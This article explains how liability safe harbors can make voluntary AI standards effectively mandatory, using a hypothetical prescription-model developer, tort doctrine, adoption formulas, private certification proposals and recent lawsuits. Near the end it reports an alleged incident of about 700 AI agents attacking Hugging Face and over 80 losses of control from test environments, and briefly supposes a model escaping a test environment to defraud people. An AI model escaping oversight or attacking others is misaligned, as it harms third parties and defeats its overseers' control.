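# How voluntary AI safety standards become mandatory through liability safe harbors

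## How a liability safe harbor works

A liability safe harbor is a rule that reduces or removes a firm's legal liability if the firm meets stated conditions. For AI, the condition is often compliance with a voluntary standard, a published specification or practice that no law requires anyone to follow. A developer that ignores the standard keeps the ordinary risk of lawsuits. If the protection is valuable enough, nearly all developers will take it, and the standard becomes mandatory in practice, though it remains optional in law. US states have enacted a few such rules for AI since 2024, and legislators have proposed many more.

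A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, sells a language model that doctors use to draft prescriptions. Its state's law gives it some protection against lawsuits over the model's errors if it publishes a model card (a public document that states a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits). Larkfield can choose not to publish one without being fined, but it then goes without that protection. The model drafts a prescription for ten times the correct dose, a hurried doctor signs it, and the patient's kidneys fail. She sues Larkfield. The card's value to Larkfield depends on how she would have fared without the safe harbor and on what the safe harbor changes at trial.

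### The lawsuit without a safe harbor

Background liability is the liability a firm would face without a safe harbor. For AI developers in the United States, it comes mainly from tort law, the rules for remedying harm caused by wrongful conduct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the country's default way of governing the most capable AI models. State judges made most tort rules case by case, so they vary from state to state.

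The patient's most likely claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), she must ordinarily show that Larkfield owed her a duty, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law recognizes the injury. She should have little trouble showing a duty. As Lawfare explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so her lack of a contract with Larkfield does not matter. Her claim would be weaker if the error had cost her only money, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss.

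Reasonable care is the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take in the same circumstances. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, illustrate the test with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case in which a man's hayrick caught fire and damaged nearby buildings. His neighbors had warned him repeatedly, and he lost even though he sincerely believed the hay was safe. In Larkfield's case, the two sides would argue over whether a careful developer would have tested the model on dosing, blocked doses above a safe maximum, or warned doctors more plainly.

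She might also sue under strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. She must show that Larkfield was a commercial seller of the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. The defect can be in the design, the manufacture of a particular item, or the warnings. Courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and a defendant whose cloud-hosted model changes every few weeks has a decent argument that it is a service.

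On either theory, she has the burden of proof, meaning she must establish the facts. *An Introduction to American Tort Law* notes that the standard in tort cases is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The State Bar of Michigan's *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* divides the burden of proof into a burden of production (bringing some evidence) and a burden of persuasion (convincing the judge or jury). If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of persuasion loses.

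This burden is heavy in AI cases. People harmed by an AI system may not know it was involved, let alone how it works, according to comments in NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A model card would help them. If Larkfield discloses in its card that the model is unreliable on kidney patients, the plaintiff's lawyer will read that line to the jury. Ramakrishnan (2026) expects the threat of tort liability to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. So a developer with no safe harbor can have a legal reason not to publish a model card, and a safe harbor for model cards creates pressure to adopt them only if it outweighs that reason.

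### The ladder of legal effect

Legislatures can attach very different consequences to the same card. The steps below are ordered from the weakest protection to the strongest, with a mandate added for contrast.

| Legal effect of the card | What Larkfield must prove | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Mere evidence | Nothing, though it may offer the card as a sign of care | Every element of her claim |
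| Rebuttable presumption | That it met the standard | Every element, and whatever the statute requires to overcome the presumption |
| Affirmative defense | That it met every condition of the defense | Every element, which may still not be enough |
| Immunity | Usually, that it qualifies | Usually, that an exception such as recklessness applies |
| Mandate (no shield) | To a regulator, that it published the card | Every element, though a missing card may help her show carelessness |

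Compliance with a standard is **mere evidence** if the state has no safe harbor. Larkfield can show the jury its card and say that careful developers publish such cards. The jury can agree and still find that Larkfield should have capped the doses. Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 reported cases that discuss industry standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive, while noncompliance was rarely enough to lose a case by itself. They found the cases through keyword searches, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey's findings, so the survey is better evidence of the general pattern than of exact frequencies. The pattern fits older doctrine. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners negligent for carrying no radios, even though this was not the industry's custom.

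In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc is more optimistic for defendants and writes that following established standards can decide most strict liability cases over AI. The case survey gives little support for that. Pennsylvania's rule is close to the opposite. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that a manufacturer may not use compliance with industry standards to show that a design is safe under the test that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, so a jury in such a case might never see Larkfield's card.

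**A rebuttable presumption** is something a court assumes until the other side brings evidence against it. If Larkfield proves that it published a proper card, the court assumes that it took reasonable care. How much this helps Larkfield depends on the type of presumption. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the default in federal civil cases, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence. The *2009 California Evidence Code* has that type and also a stronger one, which makes the other party prove that the presumed fact is false. With the weaker type, the presumption drops out of the case if the patient calls an expert who testifies that a careful developer would have capped the doses.

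But the plaintiff needed that expert anyway, because in a negligence case she already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury of it. A bare presumption of reasonable care therefore adds almost nothing to what she must do, and even the stronger Californian type mostly restates a burden she already had. A presumption may still influence a jury or a settlement, but it has real force only if the statute changes *what* she must prove.

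A Texas statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question. To overcome the presumption, the claimant must prove that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. The Supreme Court of Texas applied the statute in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, the case of a minivan passenger left quadriplegic by a crash. She had fastened a detachable rear seat belt in a way that left her lap unbelted, and in tests by her lawyers, 50 of 53 people also fastened it incorrectly. The jury found that Honda was negligent, that the design met the federal standards, and that those standards were inadequate. The trial court entered judgment for just under $26 million. The supreme court reversed, holding as a matter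 of law that the presumption applied and that she had not rebutted it, so Honda paid nothing. In a state without the statute, Honda would probably have had to fight the verdict on quite different grounds.

**An affirmative defense** defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Even if the jury finds that Larkfield's carelessness ruined the patient's kidneys, Larkfield wins if it proves that it met every condition. Because the burden of proof is now on Larkfield, the defense fails if nobody can establish what the card said on the day of the prescription, so a developer that wants to rely on such a defense has to keep good records. Texas's AI law contains one for developers that follow a recognized risk framework, as Fryc recounts.

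In practice, the labels on the ladder can overlap. In the Honda case, the parties and the lower courts treated the statutory presumption as an affirmative defense. Honda had to prove compliance, and then Milburn had to prove that the standards were inadequate. When comparing two safe harbors, what each side has to prove is therefore a better starting point than the statute's name for the protection.

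**Immunity** bars a whole class of claims. It can also spare a firm much of the cost of defending against them, which a defense that goes to a jury does not. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Cynthia Lummis, addresses a situation close to Larkfield's. It would make developers immune for errors that arise when licensed professionals use their AI products to serve clients, if the developers publish a model card and a model specification (the instructions that set the model's behavior) and tell professionals about known failures. A developer would lose the immunity for reckless or willful misconduct, or if it failed to update the documents within 30 days of a new version or of discovering a material failure, and that lapse caused the harm. The bill does not specify who must prove recklessness, which could decide a close case.

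Under such a law, the patient would probably have to seek compensation from her doctor. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) explains that immunity can encourage risky but socially useful work, but can also leave injured people without compensation and weaken a deterrent to carelessness. Congress has sometimes paired immunity with a fund to compensate victims, as it did when it shielded airlines after the September 11 attacks.

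Under **a mandate**, by contrast, the state orders every developer to publish a card and punishes those that do not. A developer that complies avoids punishment, but the patient may still be able to sue. Federal law, for instance, forbids the sale of cars that fail its safety standards, but it also provides that meeting them does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. The protection in the Honda case came from Texas law. Breaking a mandate can be enough to establish carelessness if the legislature meant the rule to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person, a doctrine called negligence per se. Hurwitz and Lu describe legal requirements as the minimum for reasonable conduct. A developer could therefore be better protected in court under an optional standard with immunity than under a compulsory standard without it.

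### Conditions on claimants, and protection for researchers

Every protection on the ladder benefits defendants, and the firm that might cause harm must take the formal step to get it. Under a conditional remedy, the claimant must take the formal step in order to sue or to recover some kind of damages. Copyright registration is the best-known American example. Another is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which bars certain vaccine lawsuits until the injured person has petitioned the Court of Federal Claims for compensation and the court has ruled. For AI, a legislature might let photographers claim extra damages over a doctored picture only if the original carried a record of its origin. Photographers would then be under pressure to adopt the standard, while the makers of image generators would feel that pressure only indirectly, if at all.

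Some proposals instead use "safe harbor" to mean legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models. Several commenters NTIA cites wanted this protection for good-faith researchers and perhaps for some auditors, while some doubted that AI companies should get a safe harbor for harms their systems cause. A safe harbor for researchers might well expose more flaws, but it would give Larkfield no reason to publish a model card, because Larkfield's liability would stay the same.

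### The standards that recur

Content provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was made or altered. The main technical standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), specifies how to attach this record to a file with a cryptographic signature. Model cards describe an AI model and usually report some results from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Hurwitz and Lu point out that much AI testing practice is still found in documents like model cards and red-team reports (accounts of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), with few mature consensus standards to support them.

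The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations on finding, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems, under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify that organizations follow it, so a company that claims to do so has to prove it from its own records.

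ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organization controls its AI work. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. A defendant can present a certificate in court much more easily than a claim to have followed guidance. But the certificate is mainly evidence about the organization, so Larkfield could hold one and still sell a model that gets doses wrong.

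That possibility is why two questions apply to all the evidence on safe harbors: whether firms adopt the standard because of the legal protection, and whether adoption reduces harm. The protection could increase adoption without reducing harm. One commenter in the NTIA report warned of "liability-washing", in which companies seek outside audits to evade liability. AI standards also have an unusual weakness here. Hurwitz and Lu observe that safety standards have historically tended to follow years of accidents and litigation, whereas AI standards are arriving before much of that experience exists. In Larkfield's state, researchers could answer the first question by counting published model cards. To answer the second, they would need to count wrong doses before and after the law, preferably also in a neighboring state without the law.

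## Economic theory of when protection compels adoption

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer of the prescription model, will publish a model card if the card costs less than the liability it removes. Let *p* be the chance that the model causes a serious harm in a given year, and *L* the amount Larkfield must pay if a court holds it liable. Let *q*₀ be the chance that a court holds Larkfield liable for the harm without the safe harbor, *q*₁ the chance with it, and *c* the yearly cost of meeting the standard.

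Without the card, Larkfield expects to pay *pLq*₀ a year in damages. With the card, it expects to pay *pLq*₁ in damages plus *c* for the card. If it cares only about average cost, it adopts the standard when

*c* < *pL*(*q*₀ − *q*₁).

The right-hand side is the value of the protection. The rule assumes for now that the card doesn't change how the model behaves, so *p* is the same with or without it.

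Suppose *p* is 2%, *L* is $500 million and *c* is $3 million. Each percentage point the protection takes off Larkfield's chance of liability is then worth $100,000 a year, so the card pays for itself only if the protection removes more than 30 points.

| Situation | *q*₀ | *q*₁ | Value of protection | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defense | 60% | 10% | $5 million | Adopts |
| Weak presumption | 60% | 45% | $1.5 million | Declines |
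| Strong defense, little background liability | 20% | 10% | $1 million | Declines |

A legislature could easily overlook the last row. If *q*₀ is below 30%, even complete immunity is worth less than $3 million, and Larkfield declines it. A state that narrows AI developers' liability in one statute therefore weakens the incentive to use a safe harbor in another. The weak presumption may even help Larkfield less than the flaws disclosed in a card help the patient's lawyer. In that case *q*₁ is above *q*₀, and complying would cost Larkfield $3 million and worsen its legal position.

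These numbers are invented, and theory cannot supply the real ones. Larkfield can get a decent estimate of *c* by asking its engineers, but it has little accident history from which to estimate *p*. Court records are not much help with *q*₀ or *L* either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that very few tort cases reach trial and that courts have awarded very different damages for similar harms. *q*₁ depends on how judges will read a statute that they may never have applied. Larkfield's lawyers would have to guess, and two competent lawyers could easily disagree by more than the 35 points that separate the strong defense from the weak presumption. The formula does show whether an increase in each quantity encourages or discourages adoption, and that a standard becomes de facto mandatory only if the inequality holds for nearly every developer.

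### When the standard also reduces harm

Now suppose that following the standard lowers the chance of harm from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Larkfield adopts when

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*Lq*₀ + *p*₁*L*(*q*₀ − *q*₁).

Larkfield saves (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*Lq*₀ by having fewer accidents, and it would save that much without a safe harbor. The rest is the value of protection for the accidents that still happen.

Suppose two model cards each cost $3 million. An empty card leaves the risk at 2%. A useful card, which Larkfield cannot complete without testing the model on dosing, cuts the risk to 1.2%, sparing patients $4 million a year in expected harm. Without a safe harbor, the useful card saves Larkfield only $2.4 million, because Larkfield expects to pay for only 60% of the harm it causes. Larkfield therefore declines to produce it, although the card is worth more to patients than it costs. The case for a safe harbor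 is strongest here, because the protection makes up the difference between the card's cost and Larkfield's savings.

But the strong defense makes the useful card worth $5.4 million to Larkfield and the empty card worth $5 million. Larkfield would adopt either one, and would prefer the empty card if it were half a million dollars cheaper. Under the weak presumption, the useful card is worth $3.3 million and the empty card $1.5 million, so Larkfield adopts the useful card and ignores the empty one. Different numbers could change this result, since Larkfield would adopt a useful card that cost $4 million only under the strong defense. But in general, a developer gains from real safety only to the extent that it still pays for accidents, and a stronger defense means it pays for fewer of them. The same is true of precautions that the standard does not mention. Cutting the risk by a further percentage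 point is worth $3 million to Larkfield if *q* is 60%, and $500,000 if *q* is 10%.

Developers have commercial as well as legal reasons to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider whose business customers bear some of the costs of unsafe models and will therefore pay more for safer ones. Competition among those customers generally leads to more investment in safety. A hospital chain might pay Larkfield extra for a model that gets doses right, which would lead Larkfield to choose the useful card, provided the hospital chain could tell the two cards apart.

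### Vague standards of care

So far *q*₀ has been fixed, but Larkfield can lower it by being more careful. How careful it will be depends on how well it can predict what a court will call reasonable. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that vague legal standards lead firms to take too little care, because a careless firm may escape liability. Vague standards can also lead firms to take too much care, because extra care improves their odds of paying nothing.

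In their model a firm chooses how much risk to take, *x*. Write *H*(*x*) for the expected harm and *F*(*x*) for the chance that a court finds that much risk excessive. At the level that is best for society, *x*\*, taking slightly more risk changes the firm's expected profit at the rate

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*H*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*H*(*x*\*),

where the primes mark rates of change. The part with *H*′ is the added harm that the firm expects to escape paying for. The part with *F*′ is the added chance of liability, multiplied by the whole bill. If the total is positive, the firm takes too much risk; if it is negative, the firm is more careful than it should be, which economists call overcompliance.

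For example, say Larkfield can spend another $1 million on tests that lower the chance of harm from 2% to 1.9%. Patients' expected gain is $500,000, so the tests are not worth their cost. But if the tests also lower the chance that a jury finds Larkfield careless from 60% to 45%, its expected damages fall from $6 million to about $4.3 million, and it will pay for them.

Whether firms take too much or too little care depends mostly on the penalty for barely missing the standard. Calfee and Craswell find that a firm may err in either direction if falling slightly short makes it pay for the entire injury, as it often does in accident cases. Where courts charge only for the harm that the shortfall added, a firm that just misses the standard owes almost nothing, and firms only ever take too little care. The formula also implies that firms take too little care when courts are so unpredictable that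 extra care barely changes the odds of liability, because *F*′ is then close to zero. Judges cannot fix this simply by aiming at the right level of care, because errors that are equally likely in both directions do not cancel out.

A safe harbor replaces this guesswork with a published standard, so it could make some developers more careful and others less careful, depending on how careful they were before. A developer that was running too many tests out of fear of liability can drop the extra ones, which may be efficient but does lead to somewhat more accidents.

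Firms also value clarity, which the adoption rule leaves out. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a firm gains nothing from exceeding a legal requirement by a wide margin, while greater uncertainty raises its chance of failing to comply. They use this to explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favorable ones to get them. Such a company might adopt a standard that costs somewhat more than *pL*(*q*₀ − *q*₁).

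### Clustering at the safe line

Susan Morse, a law professor who spent eight years as a tax lawyer, saw clients work hard to qualify for safe harbors that no law required them to use. In the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), she gives the example of lobbyists, who will tend to spend exactly $10 on food and drink for an official if the government promises not to question them for spending up to that amount.

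Her example from Texas schools is more serious. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of their enrollment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The timing does not prove that the threshold caused the fall, but it would be an odd coincidence for the share to stop so close to 8.5%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal reprimand. The worry for AI is that a safe harbor turns a minimum into a target, so that careful developers reduce their precautions to the minimum even as careless ones improve to meet it.

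*Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) pairs the safe harbor with its opposite, a rule that marks certain conduct as a definite violation. A legislature could declare that selling a prescription model without testing it on dosing is always negligent. That would put pressure on the worst developers but leave the better ones unsure how much precaution is enough. It would also protect no one from liability, so it would do little to win the support of an industry that wants that protection.

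Firms outside a safe harbor may suffer even if they have broken no law. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, attributes this mainly to intermediaries, who find it cheaper and less risky to treat the safe harbor as a requirement. For example, US employers who check new hires against the federal E-Verify database avoid penalties if a worker later proves ineligible. Some may therefore refuse anyone the database does not confirm, including eligible workers whose names were misspelled. A hospital's purchasing office might likewise refuse even a good model if it has no card. Larkfield would then lose sales as well as legal protection by declining, so the formula would understate the pressure to adopt.

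### Firms too small to pay, and firms too small to comply

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. If Larkfield were an uninsured startup with $50 million, the strong defense would be worth $500,000 a year to it instead of $5 million, and it would not adopt the standard. A safe harbor therefore gives developers the least incentive to adopt a standard when the possible harm is largest compared with their assets, which makes it less useful against catastrophes.

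Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that takes due care escapes liability entirely under negligence, whereas under strict liability its care only makes an accident less likely. A firm facing a negligence rule may therefore take proper care even if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. A strong defense has the advantage of offering much the same all-or-nothing reward.

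Lawmakers can also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve firms' decisions but may shut out firms with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if insurers cannot. A generous safe harbor could undercut insurance requirements. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that blanket immunity in exchange for certification might replace liability insurance with a cruder proxy. A certificate is cruder because Larkfield either has one or doesn't, whereas an insurer can raise Larkfield's premium slightly after every near miss.

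Small developers face a different difficulty if the cost of a standard is mostly fixed. For a hypothetical rival with a tenth of Larkfield's business and a tenth of its risk, the strong defense is worth $500,000, but running the same tests and writing the same card would cost close to $3 million. The rival therefore declines and expects to pay $600,000 a year in damages. Larkfield adopts the standard, pays $3 million for the card and expects $1 million in damages, which comes to $400,000 for each tenth of its business. The safe harbor thus leaves Larkfield's costs a third lower than the rival's for the same amount of business, and the rival's patients gain nothing from it.

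### Ball's opt-in certification

Most of these difficulties concern who writes the standard and who checks compliance. Dean Ball, a fellow at the AI policy organization Fathom, proposed an answer in his 2025 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and California legislators took up a similar design in SB 813. Under Ball's plan, a legislature sets up a commission that licenses several private certifiers, which write safety and security standards and check whether developers meet them. Joining is voluntary, and a developer that signs up with a certifier and passes is protected from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

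The certifier audits each client once a year and can withdraw a client's protection for noncompliance. The commission audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licenses. A developer loses protection for conduct that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The protection is strong but narrow. It would help Larkfield if a fraudster used the model to forge prescriptions, but probably not against the kidney patient, because her doctor used the model as intended. Developers would remain liable for violations of civil rights and consumer protection statutes, and for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people. Ball defends this distinction by comparing developers to phone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue when a fraudster uses their lines. He thinks advanced AI will be a similarly basic technology.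 If courts adopt his view without a statute, though, *q*₀ for misuse will be low, and certification will be worth little.

He also offers weaker versions. The full shield might cover only incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. Or a presumption could replace the shield and cover all tort claims. He concedes that some developers might well decline to join in that case, which is consistent with the formula.

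### Regulatory markets

Ball drew heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate. Like Ball, they want government to license competing private regulators, but their plan requires every company in a regulated field to buy the services of one. Since companies choose only which regulator to hire, no safe harbor is necessary and the adoption rule no longer applies.

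Government's main job is to set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and each private regulator works out how to achieve them. One might analyze driving data for signs of danger, while another might write conventional rules. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can invent better methods of oversight themselves, and hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers to do it. A private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, so a company that satisfied it would gain access to all of those markets.

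### Whether competing certifiers lower their standards

The obvious objection to both plans is that certifiers will compete by being lenient. The two model cards show how this could happen under Ball's plan. Every certifier grants the same shield, and with a strong defense the useful card is worth only $400,000 more to Larkfield than the empty one. A certifier that weakened its standard enough to save Larkfield $500,000 a year would win its business.

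Ball's main safeguard is a collective penalty. If a certifier was negligent, for instance by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke its license, and all of its clients would lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Ball would also protect certifiers' independence, perhaps by making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, or capping the proportion of such people on staff.

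The collective penalty works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose that using a lax certifier saves Larkfield a total of $1 million a year, and that after a revocation Larkfield would need a year to qualify with another certifier, losing protection worth $5 million. Larkfield would then avoid the lax certifier only if it thought the chance of revocation was above 20% a year. If the commission acts only after a serious harm, and the certifier has ten clients that each run an independent 2% risk each year, at least one harm will occur in about 18% of years, just short of that threshold. Good audits could raise the chance of revocation by catching a lax certifier before a harm occurs. A certifier with more clients would see more accidents among them, but the commission might hesitate to strip protection from half the industry at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants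 to reserve it for serious misconduct.

Hadfield and Clark argue that the private regulators they propose would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its license. The government would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a motive to expose rivals that cheat. Rules could limit any one regulator's market share and make it easy for companies to switch regulators. They admit that a field with only two or three AI developers may be too small to support real competition among regulators.

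They also admit that success depends on whether government pays for proper oversight, and their own examples are discouraging. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for mistaken ratings and had no formal government supervisor. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate. Neither case is quite a market of licensed regulators, and data from other industries are a better test of how certifiers treat the clients who pay them.

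Measuring outcomes is a good defense against lax regulators when harms are frequent, because a government can count car accidents or fraudulent payments and compare one regulator's clients with another's. It helps much less with rare disasters. In Hadfield and Clark's example of preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, there may be no attacks to count, so a group of experts would have to judge whether a testing company's methods justify high confidence that a model is safe.

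## Court decisions and insurance terms without a safe harbor statute

If Larkfield's state had no safe harbor, a model card might still help the company in court or make it easier to insure. Because courts and insurers already put pressure on companies to follow voluntary standards, the effect of a safe harbor is only the pressure it adds.

### *The T.J. Hooper* and industry custom

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges up the coast toward New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two barges sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning about two hours before the tugs passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater, but neither crew heard it. The only radio receivers on board were the masters' personal sets, which did not work.

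In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radio receivers, although only one shipping line on the coast did so. He wrote that common practice usually amounts to reasonable care but does not define it, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." A receiver cost little, and a tug towing half a mile of loaded barges could not easily escape a storm it learned about late. The master of the *Montrose*, one of the tugs, testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast of the storm.

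Some tugs had receivers and others did not, so Hand did not have to overrule a unanimous industry. The Supreme Court of Washington faced that harder case in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which extended Hand's approach to medicine. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and the court held doctors negligent as a matter of law for following that practice.

Larkfield would therefore gain little by showing that its rivals publish no model cards. If even a few of them test their models on dosing, the patient's lawyer can argue that they were right and Larkfield was too slack, much as Hand said of the tugs. In this way, a voluntary standard can start to bind holdouts well before most firms adopt it. But the same rule limits how much the standard protects firms that follow it, since a jury may find the whole industry's practice inadequate.

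### Standards as evidence

Courts generally let juries in negligence cases hear about industry standards. Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a case over a child's injury on a school playground. A South Carolina appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had kept playground safety guidelines from the jury, and it called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative" of the standard of care. The child's side wanted the jury to see the guidelines, so a published standard can help a plaintiff as well as a defendant. In a 2012 suit against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida ruled that even advisory guidelines are admissible, though not conclusive.

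Courts are more divided in cases about defective designs. Most states admit industry standards as evidence, according to Fryc, but a minority do not. A Pennsylvania court ruled against admitting them in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.*, a case about a collapsed scaffold. A jury that hears the evidence may still find against the manufacturer, as the jury did in the Honda case.

Standards also matter for punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct instead of compensating the victim. Fryc finds that courts often, though not always, treat compliance as a sign of good faith. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a minivan's front seat collapsed backward in a crash and killed a baby. The manufacturer had followed industry standards, but it knew about a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned of it. Tennessee's supreme court upheld punitive damages. Larkfield would be in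 a similar position if its own tests had shown errors with kidney patients and its card left them out.

In the earlier example, suppose that Larkfield's card serves only as evidence, with no statute behind it, and lowers the chance of liability from 60% to 50%. That saves $1 million a year, well short of the card's $3 million cost. With a strong statutory defense that lowers the chance to 10%, the card is worth $5 million, but the statute accounts for only $4 million of that because the card would save $1 million without it.

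### Whether AI standards already have legal force

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law. They start from the tugboat case, under which US courts judge conduct by what is reasonable, even if common practice differs. They presume that the practices in NIST's framework would count as reasonable because the agency has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted a wide range of people.

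In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests that developers have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading developers did not appear to have one, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that many are probably already breaching a duty of care. They argue that developers have weakened their own legal position by warning publicly of catastrophic risks and by making voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 that mention the framework.

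This argument gives good reason to think a judge would let a jury hear about the framework, but much weaker reason to think a developer without a halt plan would lose. NIST leaves organizations free to apply the framework to suit their needs, and Kierans and colleagues concede that neither document contains a clear template for frontier developers, so a defendant could point to many different practices and claim to have followed the framework. The White House commitment mentions the framework as an example of a forum or mechanism for developing and adopting shared standards, and joining such a forum is not the same as promising to carry out every action NIST suggests.

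*The T.J. Hooper* does not give published standards any special status either. Hand weighed the price of a receiver against the danger himself, and a court could do the same with a halt plan and find it unnecessary or far from adequate. The plaintiff also has to show that the missing plan caused her injury. In the tugboat case, the master's testimony established causation. Larkfield's patient would have to show that a company with a halt plan would have used it before her doctor signed the prescription, which seems hard to prove.

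Fryc goes further and writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. But the decisions Fryc cites on industry standards concern playgrounds, a cruise line, cars, tires and other ordinary products, and Kierans and colleagues cite no AI ruling either. A court may have relied on NIST's framework in a decision that neither work mentions, but such a decision would have been an obvious one to cite. For now, the framework's force in AI cases is a reasonable inference from older law.

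### Current suits against AI developers

The best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a teenager who died by suicide. The complaint alleged that the chatbot failed to intervene or give warnings when he expressed suicidal thoughts. According to *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025), a summary of a RAND panel, the claims included negligence, strict product liability and violations of Florida's consumer protection law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot developer would have done.

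Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The attorney general alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company and concealed serious risks.

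California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The case centers on an incident in July, when about 700 of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state is largely holding OpenAI to what the company said it would do. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public with assurances about secure test environments and close monitoring.

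The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says that it is isolating its test environments more strictly and that the July incident did not affect customer data or its services. The suit is weeks old, and the allegations are unproven.

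California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could argue for a far higher count, such as one violation per misled customer. It also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and obey court orders about its testing. Ball's certification plan would probably not have helped OpenAI, because its shield covers only harm from other people's misuse of a model.

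Suits like this one also give developers a reason to keep their safety promises vague, because a detailed promise gives a state something specific to enforce.

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California statute that month. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) argues that there is no reliable way to control the companies' AI systems. If a court agreed, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had followed NIST's framework or any other existing standard.

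### The limits of case law

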